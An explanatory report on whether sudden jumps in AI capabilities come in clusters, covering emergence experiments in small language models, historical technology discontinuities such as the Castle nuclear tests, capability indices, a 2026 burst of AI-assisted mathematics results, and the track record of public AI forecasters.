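The same split appeared in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues reset its final layers in 80 different ways and trained it further on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the mix, most runs scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, the runs split into two groups. Above 20 per cent, all 80 scored at least about as well as guessing. A model three times larger reached that level with only 10 per cent. The two groups remained distinct when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the scoring rule had not created them.

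Suppose a hacking skill appears in 30 per cent of training runs at one model size and 60 per cent at the next. A developer that knows these rates and finds the skill in the first model should still put the chance of finding it in the second at 60 per cent. Zhao and colleagues point out that the same seed produces unrelated starting points in models of different sizes, so luck with one model doesn't make luck with the next more likely. The second model has a 40 per cent chance of lacking the skill, even though progress is steady. In practice the developer doesn't know the rates, and one success is a reason to raise its estimates of both.

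Chance also affects when a model gains an ability during training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a public family of models with saved copies, or checkpoints, from throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. Every model with at least 160 million parameters did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In each run that learned to do this, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

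The leap coincided with a change in a few attention heads, the components that control which earlier words a model draws on. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the leap and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. The earlier checkpoint could then do most of what the later one did. It therefore already had nearly everything the task required, and any other ability that lacked only the same part would presumably have appeared at the same time.

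### Tasks that share a skill

Lubana and colleagues tested this more directly. They invented a language with a grammar and with rules about which words fit together, such as which things can walk. They then trained a small model to write sentences in it, unscramble sentences, and write sentences that include given words. The model learned the grammar in about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps, just as its grammar first reached its best level, its accuracy at matching subjects, verbs and objects jumped from almost zero to almost perfect. Its scores on unscrambling sentences and on including given words rose suddenly soon afterwards.

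These gains came mainly from sentences that needed only the grammar and the matching rules. Descriptive sentences required knowing which adjectives suited which nouns, and the model began to generalise about that only after roughly 10,000 steps. When the researchers added more descriptive properties to the language, this last advance came later, but the timing of the earlier ones did not change. In this experiment, tasks that relied on the same knowledge tended to jump together, and a task that relied on something else did not improve with them.

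Lubana and colleagues explain the last advance with percolation theory, which describes how scattered links join into a network. Each noun and each property is a dot, and a line joins a noun to a property if the training text has shown them together. At first the lines form many small clusters. Once there are about √(E × K) lines, for E nouns and K properties, one large cluster starts to form, and the model can infer pairings that it has never seen. The ability can therefore appear suddenly even when the supply of data is steady. A group of 90 nouns and 1,800 properties reaches this point with about 400 of the 162,000 possible lines. Four times as many properties would double the number of lines needed, which is consistent with the delay.

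*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) makes a similar argument about ordinary language models. Learning a skill should speed up improvement on every example that requires it, and some breakthroughs can come only after others. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) predicts waves of new abilities. If a model is competent at single skills, one ten times larger in scale should be equally competent at pairs of skills, and another tenfold increase should do the same for groups of four. With 100 skills, there are 4,950 pairs and about 3.9 million groups of four. But a forecaster who trusted the theory would expect these waves, because it predicts one with each tenfold increase in scale.

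This kind of clustering depends on skills having something in common. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) examines a simplified learner with separate skills, each rarer in the training data than the last. Under certain starting conditions, the learner finishes learning one skill before starting the next, so the jumps happen one at a time.

### From one model to the next

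No experiment appears to have directly tested whether a jump in one model makes a jump in its successor more likely. The closest is *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which tracked how models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters performed on 91 simple tasks during training. The tasks included putting a word into capitals, naming a country's capital city, and combinations such as translating a word and then reversing its letters.

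Models from four families learned the tasks in a similar order. The rank correlation between two models, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs. Models usually learned a combined task no earlier than its parts, but in 22 of 76 cases they learned it before at least one part. Tasks with similar internal representations also improved along similar curves, which is further evidence that related abilities rise together.

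Models from different families could be more closely correlated than models from the same family. The 1-billion and 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models had a correlation of 0.72, while the 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.92 with a Pythia model of similar size from a different organisation. A developer could therefore use a rival's published results, as well as its own, to learn something about what its next model will gain.

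However, models can learn skills in the same order but at different times. If a model gains one skill early, the developer has good reason to test for the skills that normally follow. But Liu and colleagues did not examine whether a model that is early on one skill tends to be early on others, or whether its successor is early too. The agreement in order also fell substantially when they counted a task as learned at a fraction of each model's own best score instead of at a fixed accuracy.

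A direct test of whether one surprise predicts another would need many model families trained with different data and methods, and a forecast for each model before its training began. Forecasters would revise their forecast for the next model in a family after seeing how the previous one performed. Researchers could then check whether models that exceeded their forecasts tended to have successors that exceeded the revised forecasts.

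### Predicting a jump before it happens

Some jumps need not be surprises at all. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave models extra training on examples of a single task, a process known as fine-tuning. This brought out the ability in weaker models than would otherwise show it. They described the pattern with the equation

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

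where loss is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, and A is how steeply the score rises once loss falls below the tipping point E. Fine-tuning raises E, so a model with a higher loss can get past it. The researchers fine-tuned with different amounts of data, D, and found that E followed k × (log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. They then extended this curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, to predict when a model would manage the task without fine-tuning.

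The researchers fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four predictions fell within 0.1 units of loss of the true tipping point. The method could be used to predict ahead by a factor of 4.3 in computing power for MMLU, 3.9 for school mathematics problems, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9 for common-sense questions. The largest GPT-3 model used about 13 times as much computing power as the next largest, which is well beyond this range.

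Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16 per cent. They predicted that the ability to solve these problems would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model of that size to test the prediction. After a surprise, a developer could use the same approach by fine-tuning its current model on related dangerous tasks to see which abilities are close to appearing, although this would cover only the tasks it thought of.

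Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when an ability would appear within a training run. He trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds and watched for induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A simpler component, an attention head that looks at the previous word, always formed first. It formed a median of 975 steps before induction, about 15 per cent of the training, and the order in which the 30 runs formed it almost exactly matched the order in which they developed induction. Howe then fixed his prediction rule and tested it on new runs. Induction appeared within the predicted interval in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs with a new artificial language.

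Here one development reliably signals the next, but only under certain conditions. Howe built another language in which looking at the previous word was useful in its own right, and trained ten models in a way that prevented induction. All ten showed the warning sign, but none developed induction. He eliminated these false alarms by also requiring the first traces of copying in the model's behaviour. An early jump is good evidence of a later one when researchers understand how the first leads to the second, but they seldom understand this for the abilities that concern developers most.

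### When the model stays the same

Fine-tuning is another form of elicitation that, like a larger token budget, can raise a score without new pretraining. In the experiments by Snell and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter model did little better than guessing on all four tasks when given ordinary prompts. Fine-tuning, often on only a few hundred examples, raised it above that level on tasks that otherwise required the 7-billion-parameter model.

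More fine-tuning data brought out the ability in even weaker checkpoints, so a gain from a modest first attempt did not show that a model had reached its limit. Each additional example helped less, because the effect depended on the logarithm of the amount of data. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning uncovers an ability that the model already has or speeds up one that is about to form.

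One elicitation surprise is therefore a reason to look for more in the same model. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its tests fall far short of what its model can do. Each new technique has a 50 per cent chance of producing a large gain if the tests do fall far short, and a 10 per cent chance if they don't. The first technique then has a 22 per cent chance of producing a large gain. If it does, the probability that the tests fall far short rises to 68 per cent, and the second technique has a 37 per cent chance of producing a large gain. The true figure may be lower, because the second technique may bring out the same ability as the first.

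Techniques that fail on one model can also work on the next. Wei and colleagues report that asking models to write out their reasoning beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Training LaMDA models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but made the largest better at them. A developer that drops a technique because it didn't help the last model may therefore underestimate the next one. This source of surprise is probably growing, since Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training.

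### From small models to frontier models

The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring is the same for models of any size, and large steps in computing power will make unrelated abilities appear together at any scale. Scores on related tasks probably rise together in frontier models too, since Liu and colleagues found similar patterns in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

The role of luck is harder to extrapolate to frontier models. Larger models generally succeeded more often in these experiments, so a frontier model should acquire simple skills almost regardless of its seed. Luck could still determine whether it acquires skills at the edge of its ability, but nobody can afford to train such a model 200 times to check. Baherwani and colleagues studied only models with fewer than a billion parameters and describe their tasks as relatively elementary. The experiments also cover pretraining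 and fine-tuning, but not the large-scale reinforcement learning behind much recent progress.

These experiments also cannot show how often surprises occur. Researchers usually choose tasks on which they expect abilities to appear suddenly, so the number of jumps they find does not indicate how many a new frontier model will bring, or how often one surprising model follows another. Estimating those rates requires a record of successive advances, sudden or not.

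## Whether sudden advances come in groups: the historical record

Older technologies have much longer records than AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected 38 trends from about 21 areas, including ship sizes, bridge spans, explosives and chess programs, partly to find out whether a trend that has jumped once is more likely to jump again.

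The researchers started from suspected jumps, such as the one usually credited to Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and then looked for a metric with enough data. They did not sample trends at random, so they treat their totals as a loose upper bound on how often similar technologies jump.

They measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new record − last record) / past yearly rate − years since the last record

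Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at that rate in only 5 years, so it is a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts called a discontinuity of more than 10 years substantial and one of more than 100 years large. It called a discontinuity *robust* if its researchers judged the result to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

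Twenty of the 38 trends had substantial discontinuities. There were 88 in total, of which 39 were large. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. The two AI trends, in image recognition and chess, had no substantial jumps. This is weak evidence about AI, because ten years of progress is a very high threshold in a field where a surprise like Mythos Preview amounts to months of progress.

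### Whether one jump follows another

Of the 20 trends with a substantial discontinuity, 14 had two or more. Chance alone would produce many repeats among 88 jumps spread over 38 trends, so this count doesn't establish that jumps cluster. If every trend were equally prone to jumps, and each jump were independent of the others, the number per trend would follow a Poisson distribution. The probability of k jumps in a trend would be e^(−m) × mᵏ / k!, where m is the average per trend. The table compares AI Impacts' counts with this distribution.

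| | Trends with no jump | With one | With two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All substantial jumps: found | 18 | 6 | 14 |
| Expected by chance | 3.8 | 8.7 | 25.6 |
| Robust jumps only: found | 22 | 12 | 4 |
| Expected by chance | 22.5 | 11.8 | 3.7 |

Substantial jumps were concentrated in certain trends. Measures of a product's features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Robust jumps were distributed across trends almost exactly as expected by chance, so a trend with one robust jump was no more likely than chance to have another.

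The match is less reassuring than it looks, because a second jump soon after a first is hard to classify as robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) does not count the Meidum Pyramid, built soon after Djoser's, as robust because it was unclear what trend to expect after such a leap. The classification may therefore exclude pairs of jumps that would show clustering.

The concentration of ordinary jumps is also hard to interpret because some of them come from extrapolating with the wrong curve. The Royal Navy's largest ships made eleven jumps in tonnage and six in displacement between 1637 and 1876 if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one expects growth along a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. A forecaster who kept expecting linear or exponential growth would have been surprised repeatedly by a single long acceleration. Switching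 to the hyperbola would have prevented those surprises, but the forecaster would then have greatly overestimated ship size, because the curve implied ships of unlimited size in the late 1860s.

AI Impacts also reports that large robust jumps made up 1.4 per cent of all new data points and 4.9 per cent of those in trends with at least one such jump. The higher figure includes the first jump in each trend, which is what put the trend in that group, so it doesn't measure the chance of a second jump. Only 2 of the 14 large robust jumps came after another in the same trend.

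### Faster progress after a jump

There is better evidence that jumps coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. A developer that has just seen a jump needs to know how often jumps come with such changes. Of the 20 trends that jumped, 14 also changed growth rate at the time of a jump, while at most one of the 18 that never jumped changed growth rate at all. The share of individual jumps that came with a change may be much lower than 14 in 20, since most of these trends jumped several times. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. Part of it may also be an artefact, because when records are far apart, the first record after a change in growth rate looks like a jump.

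High-temperature superconductors are a clear case of sudden advances coming in a group. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature, and for decades the highest known temperature rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around 30 kelvin, roughly the limit under the accepted theory. The discovery led others to search similar materials. One of these passed 90 kelvin the next year, a jump equal to about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin. Progress after the breakthrough averaged 5.7 kelvin a year.

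After other jumps, no further advance came for a long time. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship when it entered service in the mid-19th century. It never filled its holds, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The Egyptians built five successively taller pyramids in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

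The discovery of ceramic superconductors gave other researchers a whole class of materials to explore, while the steamship *Great Eastern* was mostly the result of a decision to build something bigger than anyone needed. An AI developer surprised by a new capability can ask whether whatever produced it also makes further advances possible. A new training method probably does, but a single oversized training run may be a one-off, like the ship.

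Some jumps were foreseeable. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, raised the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic by about 500 years' worth of progress. Grace points out that a missile has to travel very fast to go that far, and that rockets had been improving faster than aircraft. Anyone tracking rockets separately from aircraft could have predicted that this speed would jump once rockets had enough range to make the crossing.

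### Counting major innovations

Economists have studied whether innovations cluster across the whole economy, a question that grew out of the theory of long waves, in which bursts of innovation drive economic cycles of about fifty years. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, reviews the evidence and finds that several early tests were faulty. Some divided history into periods based on supposed long waves, then checked whether some periods had more innovations than others. That procedure can pick out busy stretches that arose by chance.

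A sound test compares the record with a Poisson process, in which innovations arrive independently. The comparison must allow for a rising rate of innovation, or recent decades will look like a cluster merely because there is more innovation overall. Silverberg and Lehnert estimate that the rate grows by 0.5 to 1 per cent a year. In a Poisson process, the variance of the yearly counts equals their mean. A larger variance, known as *overdispersion*, means that very busy and very quiet years are both more common than they would be if innovations arrived independently.

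Silverberg and Verspagen took this approach in *Breaking the waves*. They compared the Poisson model with a negative binomial model, which in its usual form has

variance = μ + a × μ²

where μ is the expected count and a measures the extra variation. The negative binomial model fitted better, so the clustering was real. But of the several definitions of clustering that they tested, the evidence supported only the weakest, which was overdispersion. They found no regular cycle, and no sign that one innovation set off others as an earthquake sets off aftershocks.

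A simple example shows why such clustering doesn't help a forecaster. Suppose innovations average two a year. At a constant rate, the variance is 2. If each year's rate is instead drawn at random, with equal odds of 1 or 3, the variance rises to 3, and bursts and lulls are both more common. Yet last year's count doesn't help predict this year's, because each year's rate is drawn independently. A burst is a reason to allow for a wide range of outcomes, which the forecaster should have done already, but it is no reason to expect another burst.

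Not everyone agrees that the timing is random. De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, fitted a model with repeating waves to yearly innovation counts from 1764 to 1976 and found cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. The longest cycle could have repeated only about three and a half times in that period. The counts are also uncertain because experts disagree about which innovations are major and when each happened.

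These studies test whether *unrelated* innovations come in groups. Silverberg considers it a truism that related ones do, and mentions the electrical inventions made between the 1870s and 1900. AI models in the same lineage are closely related, so the negative result for the whole economy is weak evidence about them. A better comparison is a series of devices that one group designed using the same assumptions.

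### The Castle nuclear tests

In spring 1954 the United States tested six nuclear devices at Bikini and Enewetak atolls in the Pacific, in a series called Operation Castle. The first shot, Bravo, had a predicted yield of 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT. The head of theoretical design at the Los Alamos laboratory had speculated that the yield might be as much as 20 per cent higher, but it was 15 megatons.

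Bravo's fuel was lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. Neutrons from the explosion turn some of the lithium into tritium, which fuses with the heavy hydrogen and releases energy. The designers expected only one form of lithium, lithium-6, to produce tritium, and assumed that lithium-7, which made up 60 per cent of the lithium, would do nothing. But the fastest neutrons made lithium-7 produce tritium as well.

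Several of the remaining devices used the same kind of fuel, and after Bravo the planners revised their forecasts. The table gives the forecasts from before and after the revision, in megatons. The actual yields are from a fact sheet by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA).

| Shot | Date | Lithium-7 share of the lithium | Forecast before Bravo | Forecast after Bravo | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
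| Bravo | 1 March | 60% | 6 | – | 15 |
| Romeo | 27 March | 92% | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Koon | 7 April | 92% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| Union | 26 April | 5% | 3–4 | 5–10 | 6.9 |
| Yankee | 5 May | 60% | 8 (for a different device) | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Nectar | 14 May | small role | 1.8 | 1–3 | 1.69 |

Bravo exceeded its original forecast by a factor of 2.5, Romeo by 2.75 and Union by about 2. But Nectar, which got most of its second-stage energy from uranium and plutonium, came close to its forecast. A planner who learned on 1 March that Bravo had far exceeded its forecast had very good reason to expect the same of Romeo.

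The revised forecasts did better. Union and Nectar fell within their new ranges, but Romeo and Yankee still exceeded their revised forecasts by 38 and 42 per cent respectively. The planners published the revised schedule on 14 April, more than two weeks after Romeo, so they could have used Romeo's result when they set Yankee's figure. They under-reacted, like the inflation forecasters whom Coibion and Gorodnichenko studied.

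Koon is the exception. It had as much lithium-7 as Romeo, and the planners raised its forecast by half. It yielded less than a tenth of that forecast, and only a third of the lowest yield its designers had thought likely. Neutrons from the first stage had heated the fuel in the second stage too early, a design fault that had nothing to do with lithium-7. Raising the central estimate made the error larger, and only a much wider range would have helped. Koon was also the only one of the six from the Livermore laboratory, a rival of Los Alamos, so in this report's terms it belonged to a different lineage.

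The Union test shows why investigators should keep looking for errors after finding one good explanation. Only 5 per cent of the device's lithium was lithium-7, which can hardly account for a yield about twice the original forecast. Some other part of the calculation was probably wrong too.

Bravo, the first miss, was more than twice the size of the explosion the task force had prepared for. Its fallout exposed 239 people on nearby islands to significant radiation, along with the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died within months.

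### Putting AI models on one scale

Looking for similar groups of surprises in AI requires a measure that outlasts any single benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to provide one. It uses the method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed to put models and benchmarks on the same scale. They describe the score of a model on a benchmark by

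score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50 per cent.

In the paper's units, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, the formula predicts scores of 33 per cent for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for GPT-5. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. The ECI reports the results in rescaled units.

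Ho and colleagues found that the best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers also propose using the scale to detect sudden accelerations.

The more widely models scatter around the trend, the longer it takes to detect an acceleration. Suppose the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.1 units and the rate of progress doubles from 0.55 to 1.1 units a year. After three months, the average new model is 0.14 units above the old trend, a gap that chance could easily produce. After six months, the gap is 0.28 units, nearly three standard deviations. A developer that releases a model every few months might therefore release one or two before it could tell faster progress from a lucky result.

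Analysts usually look for a break by fitting one straight line to the data, then fitting two lines that meet at whichever date gives the best fit. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, and searching for the best date improves the fit further, even in data with no break. To be evidence of a break, the improvement has to exceed what the same search would find in simulated data with a constant slope. A break near the end of a series is especially hard to confirm because the second line is fitted to only a few points.

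Several measures suggest that progress has sped up, but it's unclear when. METR found that models' *time horizon* had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that models complete with a 50% success rate. Ho and colleagues' trend corresponds to a doubling every four to five months, although part of the difference may come from converting between the two measures. In 2026 OpenAI's pretraining losses began to fall more steeply, and METR found faster development at Anthropic. These may be separate accelerations, but they could also be signs of the same one, since both companies use AI to help with research and know a good deal about each other's methods.

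### Reasoning models as a single wave

A run of strong results can also come from a single technology that is close to its limit. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued for this possibility in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted an S-shaped curve, instead of METR's exponential, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's midpoint, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice its midpoint value, so if their fit is right, the time horizon had only one doubling left after that date.

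They explained the pattern by separating a model's base ability from its *reasoning*, the use of long written chains of thought, which developers began to train directly in 2024. Their second model multiplies the two:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and base and reasoning each follow their own S-curve. The estimated midpoints were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. If both estimates were right, growth should have slowed noticeably in the second half of 2026.

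Ge and colleagues based their case for the S-curve on its closer fit, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in the time horizon itself, so the few latest models, which had by far the longest horizons, dominated the comparison. METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a doubling from one minute to two the same weight as a doubling from one hour to two. Its line explained 98 per cent of the variation. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues did not test it on models left out of the fit. They acknowledged that continued exponential growth was plausible, and said they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts were.

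The slowdown did not arrive in 2026. OpenAI's pretraining loss, which reflects base ability, began to fall more steeply about 15 months after base ability had supposedly passed its midpoint. METR's finding about Anthropic dates from the autumn, after the supposed midpoint for reasoning. AI systems also proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades. None of this directly measures the time horizon, but it is hard to reconcile with a technology that is levelling off.

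Ge and colleagues also proved a conditional claim that these events do not refute. If the effects of several technologies multiply, and each technology follows an S-curve that starts as the previous one slows, their combined effect keeps growing rapidly until the last technology levels off. Continued growth therefore depends on new breakthroughs.

If AI does advance in this way, surprises should cluster. A forecaster who measures the slope late in one wave will underestimate several models once the next wave begins. By late in that wave, the forecaster may have adopted a steeper slope and will then overestimate. The forecasts would be too low for a run of models and then too high for another, even though no surprise caused the next.

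### The burst in mathematics

The most concentrated burst of advances in any field affected by AI came in mathematics in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

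AI Impacts' older study, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, estimated that well-known conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after someone proposed them. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about 0.7 of any 100 open problems a year, or 0.35 in six months. The 32 resolutions in 2026 are about 90 times that six-month figure. The earlier record of four in one year needs no special explanation, because with independent resolutions at 0.7 a year, there is about a one in six chance that at least one of 34 years would have four or more.

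On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in his catalogue, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that they all came from one unreleased model. If that model had been slightly weaker, many of the results would have been missing together, so they are better treated as one surprise about one model than as 372 surprises. Similarly, a large increase in computing power makes several abilities appear at once.

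Counting models instead gives three events in four months. Around the start of August, OpenAI announced that it had used an early version of its Astra model to solve ten problems whose main results had not improved for at least a decade. The October release followed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. Events this close together, from two competing companies, suggest that a shared advance had made several models capable of research mathematics. Three events are too few to show whether any one made the next more likely.

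Whether the October release was an upward surprise depends on the forecast. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, which means it produced a result on about 9 per cent of them. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45 per cent. A forecaster who applied that rate to 4,000 problems would have expected 1,800 results, so the biggest day of the year would have fallen short of the forecast. The two sets of problems may have differed greatly in difficulty, which is a reason to fix the set before making the forecast.

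This calculation is not even possible for the August announcement. The programmer Simon Willison noted at the time, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), that OpenAI gave the cost of each solution, under $2,000, but not how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Ten solutions from twelve attempts would justify a very different forecast than ten from a thousand.

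Publication also makes the burst look more sudden than the underlying progress, because OpenAI released months, or possibly weeks, of work on a single day. The burst will also distort later counts, since at most 68 problems on djbinder's list remain unresolved. If fewer famous problems are solved next year, AI progress may have slowed, or the remaining problems may be harder.

### What a proper test would need

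None of these records includes a forecast for every release, written down beforehand. A developer that stated a central estimate and a range before training each model could score every release, whether or not anyone found it remarkable, as

z = (result − forecast) / standard deviation of the forecast

Dividing by the standard deviation allows a fair comparison between cautious and confident forecasts. A simple check on whether one miss helps to predict the next is the serial correlation

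r = Σ zₜ × zₜ₊₁ / Σ zₜ²

which is near zero if misses are independent and positive if misses in the same direction tend to follow one another, as they do when a developer under-reacts. Running a similar check on the size of the misses, ignoring their direction, would show whether large errors follow large errors.

The main obstacle is the small number of releases. With n independent releases, r varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. A lineage with eight releases would need an r of about 0.7 to pass the usual 5 per cent test, and only very strong clustering would produce that. A developer would need about 87 releases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. At four releases a year, that would take nearly 22 years, and the developer's methods would have changed many times by then.

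Adding more benchmarks helps less than it seems to. If k benchmarks have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For 38 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.5, that is about two. A model that beats its forecasts on 20 related coding tests has mostly produced the same surprise 20 times. Pooling the releases of several developers would add more information, but less than their number suggests, because developers copy one another's methods and buy similar chips.

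Adding a new model to a combined index can also change the results for older ones, because the new model's scores change the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks, which can then change the older models' estimated capabilities. Ho and colleagues think that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models do well yet. A forecaster should therefore save the version of the index used for each forecast, along with a rule for converting later scores to that version's scale. Otherwise, a forecast may appear wrong only because the index was revised.

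Ho and colleagues calculated their trend only from models that were the best available when they came out. That suits their purpose, but it leaves out disappointing releases and many ordinary ones, so the series cannot show a downward surprise. It could omit a model like Claude Opus 4.7, which returned to trend after a stronger predecessor.

Memory is similarly selective. AI Impacts began with developments that people remembered as breakthroughs, and many turned out not to be jumps. Penicillin, for example, produced no discontinuity in US deaths from syphilis. The researchers also found jumps where they had not been looking for them. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring many indicators continuously, with methods that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends. This would also keep a record of the uneventful results that people forget.

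The same selection can make independent misses look like clusters. Suppose ten developers each release eight models, every model has a perfectly calibrated 90 per cent forecast range, and misses are independent. Any one developer has about a 6 per cent chance of missing twice in a row at some point, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 48 per cent. Commentators would probably write about that developer's two misses, and few would mention the developers without such a streak.

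## Whether AI forecasters keep missing in the same direction

Developers rarely publish forecasts of their own models, but outsiders have predicted benchmark scores in public since 2021. Some missed badly and then predicted the same benchmark again, so their records show whether they corrected enough.

### A contest with a second round

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters worked through the platform Hypermind and gave full probability distributions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reproduces their range for MATH.

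| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent ranges. If four such ranges were calibrated and independent, two or more results would fall outside them only about 5 per cent of the time.

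The size of the MATH miss was partly due to luck, because Google announced its Minerva model on the day the question closed. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) notes that Minerva raised the record from 7 to 50 per cent, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high instead of too low. The forecasters would still have been wrong about where the field was heading.

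In 2021, Steinhardt thought even Hypermind's MATH forecasts were aggressive. In July 2022, after the first results came in, he published his own forecasts for June 2023. By that date the MATH record had reached 69.6 per cent, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU record had reached 86.4 per cent, at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better than he did.

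The Hypermind forecasters had the same evidence and an extra month. The MATH result fell within their new range, but they missed again on MMLU, and by more. Their July median for MMLU was 72.5 per cent, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published techniques would give about 74. The odds of a correct answer on MMLU were 1.6 times the forecast odds in the first round and about 2.4 times in the second.

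A correction on one kind of question didn't always carry over to others. Writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2023, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper pointed to a mid-2022 AI Impacts survey in which machine learning experts expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do so within months of the survey.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

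In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 domain experts and *superforecasters*, generalists with strong forecasting records. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

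| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants made all the forecasts in 2022, before any of the questions resolved, so these are not four successive misses. The superforecasters did revise their MATH forecasts for 2024 after a surprise. Their first forecasts had a 95th percentile of 55 per cent, barely above what Minerva had just scored. In the second stage, one participant cited Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate progress. The superforecasters raised their forecasts sharply in that stage, but their final forecasts were still too low.

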